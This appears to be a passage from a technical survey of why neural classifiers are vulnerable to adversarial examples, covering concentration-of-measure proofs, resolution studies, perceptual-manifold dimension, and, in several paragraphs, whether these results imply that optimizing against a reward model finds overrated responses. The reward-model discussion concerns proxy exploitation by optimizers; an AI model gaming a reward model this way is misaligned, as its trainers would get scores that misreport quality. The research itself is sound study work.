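Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, argue that leftover starting weights are not the main cause. If training continued indefinitely, the trained part of the weights would keep growing while the leftover part stayed fixed, so the leftover part would eventually stop mattering. They accept that real training stops long before that.

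In their own model, the data form clusters, and each cluster has a small random offset that extends into the extra dimensions. The offsets help tell the training clusters apart, so the network learns to use them whatever its starting weights were. As the gap between ambient and intrinsic dimension grows, the change per input that an attacker needs falls toward zero, much as in the thin-signal example, where a faint cue is spread over many inputs. In simulations, the remedies of Melamed and colleagues, smaller starting weights and weight decay, improved robustness only slightly, which is evidence against relying on them.

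Another of their experiments fits the leftover-weights account at least as well. They added gray borders of increasing width to handwritten digits, and the networks became easier to fool. A gray border is the same in every image, so it contains no faint cue for the network to learn. They also trained networks to tell dogs from churches in photographs at 64, 128 and 320 pixels a side. Vulnerability rose with resolution while the estimated intrinsic dimension stayed at about 30, but either account would predict this result.

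The two explanations call for different fixes. Training can in principle remove leftover slopes, since they don't improve accuracy. Fixing a classifier that depends on faint cues would require accepting lower accuracy or giving it better inputs.

The 2026 resolution study by Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured the effect in 192 modern networks, using images from 64 to 400 pixels a side, a 39-fold increase in pixel count. If the square-root law held exactly, the mean squared change needed for an attack would also fall 39-fold. For the most robust network at each size, it fell about 6-fold on photographs of food and more than 20-fold on AI-generated images. For undefended networks on the same two sets, the drop ranged from about 6.5-fold to about 130-fold, so the change needed consistently fell as images grew, but by widely varying amounts.

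In this study, large images remained easier to attack than small ones even after training on adversarial examples. On the food photographs, fooling a ResNet-50 (a standard image network) trained this way took 23 times the mean squared change needed to fool an undefended one at 64 pixels and 33 times at 400, so the defense helped somewhat more on large images.

The study's results for CLIP, a large model trained to match images with captions, are harder to explain by starting weights. The researchers kept CLIP's image encoder frozen, trained only a small classifier on top, and resized every picture to 224 × 224 before feeding it in, so the encoder always read the same number of inputs. Nonetheless, the mean squared change needed on the food photographs fell about 6.5-fold as the pictures became more detailed and the number of pixel values the attacker could set rose from 12,288 to 480,000.

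Salvatore and colleagues offer indirect evidence about free directions. Images that CLIP confidently matches to a caption vary along more than 135,000 of 150,528 dimensions, even when the caption is gibberish. Real photographs of one kind of scene vary along about 20. Training evidently left CLIP's response poorly controlled across most of the input space. But the measurement doesn't show how steep the response is there, or whether that response comes from the random starting weights. To find out, someone would have to compare a large network's weights before and after training, along directions in which its data barely vary.

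Reward models start differently, because engineers usually build them from trained language models. Where the preference data don't vary, training would presumably leave them with whatever the language model had learned, rather than with random slopes. This could be better or worse for a designer, and neither the square-root law nor the theorems of Melamed and colleagues cover it.

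## Proofs that every input lies near an error

The explanations so far depend on a network's initial weights and its training data, so better training might remove the problem. In 2018, several groups proved results that apply to every classifier, because they rely only on how the data are spread through a high-dimensional space. If these results also applied to reward models, no training method could keep errors away from ordinary inputs unless it eliminated errors entirely.

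### Why nearly all of a sphere lies near its equator

The simplest of these proofs concern a sphere. In n dimensions, a sphere of radius 1 is the set of points whose squared coordinates add up to 1. The squared coordinates therefore average 1/n, and a typical coordinate of a random point has a size of about 1/√n. A point's height above the equator is one of these coordinates, so in high dimension almost every point lies close to the equator. The same is true of any other equator, because any direction can serve as "up".

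| Dimensions | Heights that include 95% of the area | Share of the area within 0.1 of a given half sphere |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | −0.95 to 0.95 | 55% |
| 500 | −0.088 to 0.088 | 98.7% |
| 150,528 | −0.0051 to 0.0051 | all but less than 10⁻³²⁶ |

The last column covers the half sphere and everything within a distance of 0.1 of it along the surface. In three dimensions this adds a thin strip, but in 500 dimensions the strip contains almost all of the other half.

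A set that fills half the sphere could have any shape, and one might hope that some shape keeps farther away from the rest. The isoperimetric inequality rules this out. In its familiar form, it states that a ball has the smallest surface of all shapes with the same volume. Paul Lévy's version for the sphere concerns growth: if we take a set that fills half the sphere and add every point within a distance ε, the result is smallest when the set is a half sphere. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, combine this with an explicit bound. The enlarged set covers at least

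1 − √(π/8) × exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2)

of the sphere. Any set that fills half of a 500-dimensional sphere, however scattered, therefore comes within 0.1 of about 95% of the sphere by this formula, and of 98.7% by the more exact calculation in the table. Mathematicians call this property concentration of measure: nearly all points lie close to any set that fills half the space.

### Two concentric spheres

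Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, built a task of classifying points as lying on a sphere of radius 1 or on a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same center, both in 500 dimensions. The right answer depends only on a point's distance from the center, so a perfect classifier exists, and its boundary can stay 0.15 away from both spheres.

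They trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million random points and tested it on 10 million new points from each sphere, where it made no errors. They then searched for errors by following the gradient, moving the point back onto its own sphere after each step so that its true class could not change. On the inner sphere, this search found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from a random starting point. That is close for this space, since the nearest two of 10,000 random points on the inner sphere were 1.25 apart.

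Every error in this experiment lay on the sphere, so it could have appeared as an ordinary test point, unlike errors in the free directions.

The researchers repeated the training with 10, 20 and so on up to 100 dimensions. Below 100, the search found no errors, although a failed search doesn't prove there were none. At 100 dimensions, the average distance to an error settled at about 0.7.

Their theorem relates this distance to accuracy. For any classifier that gets at least half of the inner sphere right, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most of the order of

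Φ⁻¹(accuracy) / √n,

where Φ⁻¹ reverses the normal distribution function Φ. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33, because 99% of standard normal draws fall below 2.33. The formula follows from the isoperimetric inequality. The error region that stays farthest from everything else is a cap around one pole. To contain 1% of the area, the cap has to extend down to a height of 2.33/√n, and nearly all other points have a height close to zero.

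With a constant of 1, which Gilmer and colleagues use in their plots, an error rate of 1% limits the average distance to the nearest error to at most 0.104 for n = 500 and 0.0060 for n = 150,528. Reducing the error rate raises this limit very slowly. For the limit to double to 0.208 in 500 dimensions, the error rate has to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 600,000. If the network with no observed errors was wrong once in 10 million points, its average distance could have been at most about 0.23, so its 0.18 was fairly close to the limit.

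The same held for 60 networks of three designs, one of them with eight layers and 29 million parameters. Whenever the researchers could measure an error rate, the average distance was close to the largest the theorem allows. In this task, a network can become much more robust only by making far fewer errors.

### A network that is nearly always right for the wrong reasons

One of the three designs is simple enough to show where such rare errors come from. It squares weighted sums of the inputs and adds them up. After a suitable rotation of the coordinates, this amounts to calculating

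a₁z₁² + a₂z₂² + … + a₅₀₀z₅₀₀²

and answering "inner sphere" if the total is below 1. The network is perfect if every coefficient lies between 1/1.3², or about 0.59, and 1.

For a random point, no single square dominates, so the total depends almost entirely on the average coefficient. If that average is 0.8, the total is about 0.8 on the inner sphere and 1.35 on the outer one, and the network classifies both correctly, even if many coefficients are 0.3 or 1.2. But an attacker can move along the inner sphere toward an axis whose coefficient is 1.2. Where the sphere meets that axis, the total is 1.2 and the network gives the wrong answer.

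After training on 1 million points, this network made no errors on 20 million test points, yet most of its 500 coefficients were outside the correct range. Gilmer and colleagues report 325 wrong coefficients and an estimated error rate of 10⁻²⁰ in their main text, but 394 and 10⁻¹¹ in a figure caption. The two sets of numbers probably come from separate training runs.

With an unlimited supply of new points, the same network got all 500 coefficients right and had no adversarial examples. So high dimension didn't make errors inevitable, but it made it easy for a network to be almost perfect with most of its coefficients wrong. Ordinary training also does little to correct them, because it minimizes the average loss. When the researchers continued training a perfect network, the average loss fell, but adversarial examples appeared within 1,000 steps.

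High dimension can even help the defender. In *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features*, Garg, Sharan and colleagues (2018) solved the two-sphere task with a modest amount of data by using the distances between points. In high dimension, two random points on a sphere of radius r are almost always about r√2 apart. Pairs on the inner sphere are about 1.41 apart, pairs on the outer sphere about 1.84, and mixed pairs about 1.64. If we link every pair closer than 1.49, all the inner points are linked to each other and every outer point is isolated. A new point can then be classified by its links, which don't change when the point moves by up to 0.0375. Garg and colleagues proved that the share of points on which this fails shrinks exponentially as the dimension grows.

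This is consistent with the sphere theorem, which limits robustness only at a given error rate. Here the error rate falls so quickly with dimension that errors can remain far away.

### The cube theorem

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, every possible image is a point in an n-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, not a point on a sphere. Shafahi and colleagues proved a similar theorem for this cube.

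Let U be the highest density that a class reaches anywhere in the cube, where a class spread evenly over the whole cube has a density of 1. Suppose that the classifier assigns this class to at most half of the cube's volume. Then pick a random member of the class. The chance that the classifier gets it wrong, either immediately or after a change of Euclidean length at most ε, is at least

1 − U × exp(−πε²) / (2πε).

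The published theorem has 2π instead of π in the exponent. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues identified this as a typo and took the correct version from the theorem's own proof, which has four steps:

1. Start with points whose n coordinates are independent standard normal draws. In this space, half-spaces (everything on one side of a flat boundary) grow the slowest. If a set has a probability of at least one half, the points within a distance t of it have a probability of at least Φ(t).
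2. Replace each coordinate z with Φ(z). This turns normal draws into numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the points now fill the cube evenly. The slope of Φ is never more than 1/√(2π), or about 0.4, so two points that were 2.5 × ε apart end up at most ε apart.
3. It follows that for any set filling half of the cube, the points within a distance ε of it fill at least Φ(2.5 × ε) of the cube.
4. Apply this to all the images that the classifier assigns to some other class, which fill at least half of the cube. A member of the class is safe only if it is farther than ε from all of them. Safe images fill at most 1 − Φ(2.5 × ε) of the cube, so they make up at most U times that share of the class. The formula above is a slightly weaker version of this result.

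Suppose that images are spread evenly over the cube and each of two classes occupies half of it. Each class then has a density of 2, so U = 2. For ε = 1, exp(−π)/(2π) is 0.0069, so at least 98.6% of each class is either misclassified or within a distance of 1 of an image with the other label. Lowering U to its minimum of 1 would raise this bound to 99.3%, but the class would then fill the whole cube, and the classifier would get at least half of it wrong before any attack.

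A distance of 1 is small for an image. Spread evenly over the 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 picture, it changes each by 1/√3,072, or 0.018, which is about 4.6 of the 255 brightness steps in an 8-bit image. Spread over the 150,528 numbers of an ImageNet crop, it changes each by 0.0026, or about two thirds of a step. The dimension n doesn't appear in the bound, and matters only because the same total distance changes each number less when there are more numbers.

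The strength of the guarantee depends heavily on how distance is measured. Goodfellow and his co-authors altered the panda photograph under a limit on the largest change to any single number. For that measure, the cube theorem gives the same bound as for Euclidean distance, so it guarantees very little when ε is small. In the two-class example with a limit of 0.03 per number, it guarantees that an attacker can succeed on only about 6% of images, whatever their size. No theorem could guarantee much more without further assumptions. If the true classes depend only on whether one particular pixel is brighter than 0.5, a perfect classifier can ignore all the others, and an attacker with this limit can change its answer only on the 6% of images in which that pixel is between 0.47 and 0.53.

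The bound also weakens quickly when a class is less spread out. If each number in a CIFAR-10-sized image varies over a range of 0.9 instead of 1, the class fills only 0.9³⁰⁷² of the cube, and U is more than 10¹⁴⁰. The theorem then guarantees nothing until ε reaches about 10, or 0.18 per number. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues call data localized when nearly all of their probability lies in a region of exponentially small volume like this one, and they found that the image classes they tested are localized.

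### What counts as an adversarial example

The proofs also disagree about what an attacker has to achieve. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, distinguish three definitions:

- Under the error-region definition, the attack succeeds if the classifier is wrong about the altered input.
- Under the changed-prediction definition, it succeeds if the classifier's answer differs from its answer on the original input.
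- Under the corrupted-instance definition, it succeeds if the classifier's answer differs from the true label of the original input.

All three definitions agree if the classifier was right about the original and the change is too small to affect the true label, as with the panda photograph. They disagree when the true label changes. If someone gradually redraws a 3 as an 8, a perfect classifier changes its answer when the digit changes. This counts as a successful attack under the changed-prediction definition, even though the classifier has made no mistake.

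*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) uses the error-region definition. The proof assumes that the classifier makes some errors and that the data are concentrated, but the space can otherwise have any shape. It uses the concentration function α(b), the largest share of the data that can lie farther than b from a set containing at least half of the data.

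Suppose the error rate is greater than α(b). Then more than half of the data must lie within b of an error. If not, the points with no error within b would make up at least half of the data, so by concentration all but a share of at most α(b) of the data would lie within b of those points. Since errors make up more than α(b) of the data, at least one error would lie within b of a point that has no error within b, which is a contradiction. Concentration then applies again, this time to the points within b of an error, so all but a share of at most α(c) of the data lie within b + c of an error.

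This covers the sphere, the cube and normally distributed data. It also covers any data made up of n independent parts, with distance measured by the number of parts changed. Diochnos and colleagues calculated that, for strings of 10,000 random bits and a classifier that starts with a 1% error rate, an attacker can raise the error rate to 50% by changing about 117 bits and to 99% by changing about 234.

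These proofs show that errors exist nearby, but an attacker might still be unable to find them. For data with independent parts, *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) gives attacks that do find them, with a running time that grows only as a power of n, provided the original error rate isn't vanishingly small. This supports the conjecture's third premise, that optimization finds the bad inputs, but only for data of this kind.

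*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* uses the changed-prediction definition instead, so its result holds even if the classifier makes no errors. It assumes that images come from a generator, a function that turns d normally distributed numbers into an image. The generator is smooth, meaning that moving the d numbers by some distance moves the image by at most L times that distance. If no class contains more than half of the images, a change of length 2L can change the classifier's answer on more than 80% of them.

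Images in this setup have a typical length of at least about √d, after rescaling. With L = 1, the change is therefore at most about 20% of the image's length for d = 100 and 2% for d = 10,000. The relevant dimension is how many numbers the generator starts from, not the number of pixels, so it is closer to intrinsic than to ambient dimension.

Since the theorem allows perfect classifiers, it should apply to people too. Either small changes can fool human vision, or natural images don't come from a smooth generator with a large d.

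The researchers also compared their bound with real networks, using a generator with d = 100 trained on CIFAR-10. The bound implies that a change of at most 10% of an image's length can fool any classifier on a quarter of the images. Changes of about 0.02% were enough to fool two ordinary networks, and 0.2% was enough for one trained on adversarial examples. These networks were 50 to 500 times more fragile than the bound requires. The researchers suspect that their bound is loose, but the gap is large enough that other causes, such as leftover slopes and faint cues, could also contribute.

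| Proof | Data | What the attacker must achieve | Must the classifier already make errors? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gilmer and colleagues | Two concentric spheres | Reach an error | Yes |
| Mahloujifar and colleagues | Any concentrated space | Reach an error | Yes |
| Shafahi and colleagues | A cube, with limited density | Get a label other than the original's true class | No |
| *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* | Output of a smooth generator with normally distributed input | Change the classifier's answer | No |

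### What would have to hold for a reward model

Despite these differences, every proof needs some version of three premises before it has practical consequences:

- The data are spread so widely that any set containing half of them comes close to nearly all the rest.
- The distance suits the problem, so inputs that are close together deserve nearly the same judgment.
- The attacker has a large enough target, either an error region with a meaningful share of the data or other labels that fill at least half of the space.

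In *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, Zhao (2026) restates the sphere results but doubts that they alone explain adversarial examples in practice. Zhao points out that real images aren't spread evenly over a sphere and that human perception doesn't follow a simple measure of distance.

A reward model returns a score instead of a class label, so we have to define what counts as a failure. Mahloujifar and colleagues note that their proof works for any bad event, not just a wrong label. We could, for instance, call a response overrated if its score is at least 2 points above its true value. The third premise then holds if a modest share of ordinary responses is overrated, which seems easy to satisfy.

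The first premise is much harder to satisfy. If responses consisted of 2,048 tokens chosen independently, and 1% of responses were overrated, then by the formula for independent parts, replacing at most 138 tokens would turn 99% of responses into overrated ones. But the words in real text depend heavily on each other. If half of a model's responses are in English and half are in French, the English responses make up half of the data, yet changing 138 tokens won't turn a long French response into an English one. Data that fall into widely separated groups like these aren't concentrated, so the proof doesn't apply to them as a whole. It could still apply within a group, such as the responses to one prompt, if those are spread widely enough.

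Counting changed tokens also fits the second premise poorly, because two responses that differ in one word may deserve opposite judgments. The proof would still show that an overrated response exists, but that response might be better or worse than the original. The proof therefore can't establish the conjecture's fourth premise, that the inputs the optimizer finds are bad by the true objective.

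The changed-prediction approach is even less useful for scores. Its closest equivalent would be a large jump in the score after a small edit, and in a concentrated space, any score that varies much must have such jumps. In the earlier example of 2,048 independent tokens, if changing one token never moves the score by more than 0.01, McDiarmid's inequality implies that at least 98% of responses score within 0.69 of the average. If scores vary more widely than this, some single-token edits must move the score by more than 0.01.

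The same rule applies to the true objective. If real quality varies widely across responses in such a space, some small edits must change it a lot, so a jump in the reward model's score isn't necessarily an error. A function that gives every input the same score would be perfectly robust but useless, so Garg and colleagues, who define robustness for functions that return a number, require the function to vary across the data.

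Even where the error-region proof applies, it doesn't show that nearby errors are larger than those in ordinary responses. In the example with independent tokens, it guarantees a nearby response that is overrated by at least 2 points. But 1% of ordinary responses were already overrated by that much, so best-of-64 sampling has about a 47% chance of drawing at least one of them without any edits.

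## Whether real images fit the proofs

The proofs in the last section apply to data that are widely spread through a high-dimensional space. Photographs may be too bunched up to qualify. Human vision is some evidence for this, because tiny changes to a picture rarely fool us. In *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) proved that a robust classifier can exist only if the data are localized, meaning packed almost entirely into an exponentially small volume. (They call such data "concentrated", which is close to the opposite of what concentration of measure means.) If people are robust classifiers of photographs, then photographs must be localized.

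### Localized and well-separated classes

The proof starts from a robust classifier. Let A be the region of inputs that it labels "cat". A cat picture is safe only if every point within a distance ε of it is also in A. The safe pictures therefore lie in what remains of A after removing an outer layer of thickness ε, and in high dimension that layer contains almost all of A's volume.

The Brunn–Minkowski inequality makes this exact. It concerns the nth root of a region's volume, which behaves like a width. Thickening a region by ε adds at least the width of a ball of radius ε. Pal and colleagues scale the inputs to fit inside a ball of radius 1, so this added width is at least ε times the width of A. Peeling the layer off leaves at most a share 1 − ε of A's width, which gives

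volume of the safe region ≤ (1 − ε)ⁿ × volume of A.

A CIFAR-10 picture consists of n = 3,072 numbers, so for ε = 0.01 the factor (1 − ε)ⁿ is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴. If a classifier withstands changes of size ε on 99% of cat pictures, those pictures must all fit into that share of A.

Data can be localized and still be easy to attack. Images whose pixel values vary over a range of 0.9 instead of 1 are localized, but they may be spread uniformly over their slightly smaller cube. The cube theorem applies to that cube if we shrink all the distances by 10%. If a classifier splits the smaller cube evenly between two classes, nearly every image is either misclassified or within 0.9 of an image with the other label. The same theorem guarantees nothing at this distance if we apply it to the full cube, so errors may be close by even when the theorem gives no guarantee.

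Pal and colleagues therefore add a condition about separation. Suppose that each class has a region containing all but a share δ of its members, and that at most a share γ of its members lie within 2ε of the other classes' regions. Then some classifier has an error rate of at most δ + γ under any change of length ε. It labels everything within ε of a class's region as that class, except where two of these enlarged regions overlap. With δ = 1% and γ = 2%, it fails on at most 3% of inputs, whatever the dimension. The theorem doesn't provide a way to find this classifier from training data. (Yao-Yuan Yang and colleagues have measured the gaps between classes in common image sets and found them wider than the usual attack sizes.)

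An example on a sphere shows why the earlier proofs don't cover such data. One class lies in a small cap around the north pole, with its members' distances from the pole spread evenly between 0 and 0.1. The other class is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. Shafahi and colleagues' sphere theorem, like their cube theorem, depends on the highest density that a class reaches. In high dimension, almost all of a cap's area is near its rim, so spreading the distances evenly makes the density grow without limit near the pole, and the theorem guarantees nothing.

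A classifier that cuts the sphere at the rim of the cap is also fairly robust. A change of 0.01 can move only the outermost tenth of the first class across the rim, and almost none of the second class, because nearly all of that class lies near the equator. If the classes are equally common, the attacker succeeds on about 5% of points in any high dimension. But a change of 0.1 can move every member of the first class out of the cap.

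Pal and colleagues also describe a more robust version, in which the two classes are concentrated around opposite poles. Suppose each class covers a hemisphere and the distances of its points from the pole are spread evenly. A change of 0.1 then moves only about 6% of points across the equator, in any dimension. If the points were instead spread evenly over the surface, the same change would move about 97% of them across in 500 dimensions. The space, boundary and attack are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how the data are distributed.

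They also tried to exploit this kind of structure in handwritten digits. Their classifier rebuilds a test image from a few training images and takes a majority vote among their labels. It was about 97% accurate, and for each test image they could prove that its answer stays the same throughout a certain region. They then attacked randomized smoothing, a standard defense that takes a vote over many noisy copies of the image, using only changes within the regions where their own classifier can't be fooled. Smoothing's accuracy fell below the 10% expected from random guessing once the changes reached about 40% of the image's length. Restricting the attack this way favors their method, but the result shows that a classifier built around the data's structure can withstand some large changes that defeat a general defense.

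### Enlarged digits

Shafahi and colleagues tested the role of dimension with "big MNIST", in which they replaced each pixel of a handwritten digit with a b × b block of identical pixels. With b = 2, a 28 × 28 image becomes 56 × 56, and the number of inputs rises from 784 to 3,136.

They proved that this makes no difference to the best robustness that any classifier can achieve, once distances are multiplied by b. The proof turns each kind of classifier into the other:

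- **From large to small.** To classify a small image, enlarge it and give it to a classifier for large images. A change of length ε becomes b² copies of each pixel's change, with a total length of b × ε.
- **From small to large.** To classify a large image, average each block and give the result to a classifier for small images. A change of length b × ε shrinks to at most ε, because the square of an average is never more than the average of the squares.

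Any weakness shared by all classifiers for images of one size is therefore shared by all classifiers for the other size, with the same change per pixel. In the cube theorem, the enlarged digits' much higher peak density cancels the effect of the extra dimensions.

Networks trained in the ordinary way nonetheless became far easier to fool as the digits got larger, as did the networks Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained on enlarged CIFAR-10 pictures. Networks trained on adversarial examples behaved as the theorem predicts. The change needed to fool them doubled in length from 28 × 28 to 56 × 56 and doubled again at 112 × 112. The extra fragility under ordinary training therefore came from the training, since a better classifier existed at every size.

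Shafahi and colleagues conclude that the data distribution, rather than dimension, is the main cause of adversarial vulnerability. The theorem supports this only when the extra pixels are copies of existing ones, which add no information. A camera with more pixels records new detail, and a classifier can learn to depend on that detail.

### The same photographs at several resolutions

The pictures that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues shrank to several sizes do contain extra detail at higher resolution. The researchers used three sets:

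- 4,500 pictures of vegetable seeds in 15 classes.
- 15,000 photographs of 30 kinds of food.
- 17,411 AI-generated images, for which the task is to name which of ten image generators produced each one.

They trained four kinds of network with four types of training or defense, at four resolutions for each set.

To check whether the classes are localized, they drew a box around each class, with its sides along the class's own directions of variation. If the box has volume V, its typical side is the nth root of V. Their averages over classes work out as follows:

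| Image set | Typical side at 32 × 32 pixels | Typical side at 96 × 96 pixels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vegetable seeds | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Food | 0.44 | 0.10 |
| AI-generated images | 0.28 | 0.07 |

With a typical side of 0.45, the box fills only 0.45³⁰⁷² of the unit cube. At higher resolution the box has more sides and they are shorter, so the classes become more localized.

A weakness of these estimates is that a seed class has only 300 pictures, while a 96 × 96 image has 27,648 dimensions, and a box drawn around too few points has no volume. The researchers therefore flipped, rotated, cropped and compressed the pictures to get at least 30,000 per class. That is still barely enough at 96 × 96, and the shortage makes the box too thin in some directions. For independent images of pure noise, the shortage would shorten the typical side by about 30% between the two resolutions. The measured sides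 shrank by 76% to 88%, so the shortage probably doesn't explain most of the trend, although 100 altered versions of one picture provide less information than 100 independent pictures.

The box around all the seed pictures also had a typical side of only 0.10 at 96 × 96. Most of the localization is therefore shared by the whole image set, and a smaller part distinguishes one class from another. The researchers didn't test whether the classes are well separated, a test they consider generally intractable for real images.

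The cube theorem gives no useful guarantee for classes this localized. Even for the seeds at 32 × 32, it guarantees errors only when the typical change per number reaches about 0.5, half the range from black to white. An attacker allowed to change images that much could turn every one into the same gray square. Real attacks in this study needed a typical change of about 0.01 per number or less.

Yet the networks did become easier to fool at higher resolution, at least per pixel. The ResNet-50 trained on adversarial examples was the most robust network on the seed pictures at three of the four resolutions. These are the changes needed to fool it on 90% of the images it had classified correctly:

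| | 64 × 64 pixels | 400 × 400 pixels | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Input numbers | 12,288 | 480,000 | 39 times as many |
| Mean squared change | 0.000242 | 0.0000432 | 5.6 times smaller |
| Typical change, in steps of 1/255 | 4.0 | 1.7 | 2.4 times smaller |
| Total Euclidean length | 1.7 | 4.6 | 2.6 times larger |

The last row follows from the first two. The squared length is the mean squared change times the number of inputs, so it rises by a factor of 39/5.6, or about 7, and the length rises by the square root of that. The high-resolution network is harder to fool when the change is measured by Euclidean length, but easier when it is measured per pixel.

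Whether dimension hurts this network therefore depends on the choice of measure. A person comparing two printed pictures would probably care about the change at each point. An optimizer that moves a fixed Euclidean distance at each step would have to travel 2.6 times as far on the larger image.

The 2.6 falls between two simple predictions. If the pixels had merely been copied, the best achievable length would have grown 6.25-fold, with no change per pixel. If the square-root law for untrained networks had held exactly, the length would have stayed the same. The trained network therefore lost robustness compared with the copied-pixel benchmark, but less than the square-root law predicts.

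On the food photographs, all 16 combinations of network and defense needed a longer total change at 400 pixels a side than at 64. On the AI-generated images, 7 of the 16 needed a shorter one, so higher dimension hurts those combinations by either measure. The largest drop was for a MobileNet trained on adversarial examples. Its mean squared change fell by a factor of about 340, and its total length fell to roughly a third. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suggest that resolution matters more when a task depends on weak cues. This fits the thin-signal example, since the traces that identify an image generator are presumably faint and spread over many pixels.

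Higher resolution also made the networks more accurate before any attack, so a high-resolution network may still get more images right overall when an attack can make only very small changes.

### The images a network accepts

If neither the pixel count nor the proofs explain how fragile a network is, the cause may be in the network itself. Salvatore and colleagues attribute this fragility to the dimension of the network's perceptual manifold, meaning all the inputs it confidently assigns to one class. A different training method might shrink this manifold, even though designers can't easily change the ambient dimension of photographs.

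To sample from the manifold for "cat", they start with an image of random noise and follow the gradient until the network classifies the image as a cat with more than 90% confidence. They repeat this up to a million times and measure the dimension of the resulting images. For a standard CIFAR-10 network with 94.8% accuracy, the participation ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, and the two-nearest-neighbor method gave at least 500. For real photographs of one class, the same two measures gave about 10 and 20.

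CLIP showed the same pattern. When the search could set only 32 × 32 pixels, the participation ratio was about 2,650 for both "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a truck". Real photographs typically have a similarity score of about 0.3 for such simple captions, but the researchers required at least 0.6, and the images they found looked like noise to people. The conjecture predicts this kind of error from a learned proxy, with noise-like images scoring above real photographs.

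A simple model shows why a high dimension might bring errors closer. Suppose that the manifold is a filled ellipsoid that extends in d of the D dimensions and is flat in the rest. The expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is about

(D − d)/6 + (√(d/6) − R)²,

where R is the ellipsoid's typical radius and the second term is zero if R is greater than √(d/6). Each dimension that the ellipsoid lacks adds 1/6, because that is the mean squared difference between two random numbers from 0 to 1. For D = 3,072, Salvatore and colleagues report a squared distance of about 500 when d is small and about 50 when the ellipsoid extends in every direction. Two random images are about 512 apart by the same measure.

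The model explains a large drop in distance, but the distances it predicts are still larger than those of real adversarial examples. Even for the full-dimensional ellipsoid, the squared distance is 50, which is a length of about 7.1. The standard CIFAR-10 test allows each number to change by at most 8/255, which limits the length to about 1.7, so the ellipsoid is about four times too far away. In real networks with very high-dimensional manifolds, the measured distance fell toward zero, so something besides the number of dimensions must bring the manifold so close.

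### Dimension and robust accuracy in 18 networks

Salvatore and colleagues then compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks with different levels of robust accuracy, the share of images a network classifies correctly under attack. More robust networks had lower-dimensional manifolds, and random images were farther from those manifolds, even though nobody had trained the networks to reduce the dimension. The same trend appeared among networks for ImageNet photographs.

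| Robust accuracy | Participation ratio of the manifolds | What the samples look like |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | about 3,060 | Noise |
| 43% | 1,397 to 3,016, depending on the class | Noise |
| 60% | 289 for horses, 307 for dogs | Recognizable for these two classes |
| 71% | 80 for deer, 133 for dogs, 140 for horses | Recognizable for these three classes |

The trend is clear but doesn't establish that dimension is the cause. Training on adversarial examples could separately raise robust accuracy and shrink the manifold. The second row also weakens the claim that the dimension has to fall first. The network in that row has 43% robust accuracy, yet its manifold for frogs has nearly as many dimensions as that of the network with no robust accuracy.

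The confidence threshold is another complication. Standard networks are often at least 95% confident about test images, so photographs of cats qualify for a cat manifold that requires 90%. Robust networks are typically only 60% to 70% confident when they classify an image correctly, so their manifolds probably leave out most of the photographs they get right. The same threshold is therefore stricter for robust networks, and a stricter threshold usually gives a smaller set, which could explain part of the fall in dimension.

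Distance to the manifold also differs from distance to an error. For the networks with the lowest-dimensional manifolds, the squared distance to the manifold was about 600, so the distance itself was more than 24. The most robust networks still fail on more than a quarter of test images under changes of length 1.7 or less, though they would get some of these wrong without any attack. Reaching the manifold is much harder than causing an error, because it requires making the network 90% confident in one chosen class, while an error only requires some wrong class to rank first.

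### Does the starting noise produce the high figure?

The sampling method may have produced much of the figure of 3,060. If a network is fragile, a tiny change to a noise image is enough to make the network classify it as a cat. The resulting sample is still almost the same noise, and a large collection of noise images varies in nearly every direction regardless of the network. A million images of pure noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063 at CIFAR-10 size and about 131,000 at ImageNet size. Salvatore and colleagues report about 3,060 for the standard CIFAR-10 network and over 130,000 for a standard ImageNet network.

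For a fragile network, the participation ratio mostly describes the starting points. It also confirms that a confidently accepted image lies close to almost any noise image, but the distance measurements already show this, so high dimension and short distance are not independent pieces of evidence.

The robust networks are the best control. The researchers sampled them from the same kind of noise, and the most robust had an average participation ratio of about 250, so the method can return low figures. But the procedure wasn't identical for every network, because some, mostly the more robust ones, needed added noise or momentum for the search to succeed.

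Salvatore and colleagues also started the search from photographs. For the "truck" manifold, the distances were slightly shorter than from noise and gave nearly the same ranking of networks. This supports using noise to measure distance. They don't report the dimension of these samples, which would be the more useful check. If a fragile network needs only a tiny change, samples that start from photographs should stay close to photographs, and their participation ratio should be low.

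An earlier experiment avoids the noise problem. In *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022) started from a training image of one class and searched for an image that the network confidently assigned to another, moving only within a random slice of the input space. Two flat sets usually meet if their dimensions add up to at least that of the whole space, as a line and a plane do in three dimensions. So if random slices with d dimensions reliably contain confident "cat" images, the set of such images has a dimension of at least about 3,072 − d. For a CIFAR-10 network with over 90% accuracy, slices with fewer than 72 dimensions were enough for every class, which puts the dimension of all ten sets above 3,000.

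That result supports the high figure for standard networks, but this measure also mixes dimension with distance, because a set counts as higher-dimensional if it is large compared with its distance from the starting image. Fort and colleagues also found a trend in the other direction, with higher-dimensional manifolds in networks that were more accurate and more robust to corrupted data. Robustness to corrupted data is different from robustness to adversarial attacks, so the two papers (which share two authors) don't directly contradict each other. Still, a high-dimensional manifold can't be a general sign of a bad network.

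### Does the human figure count too little?

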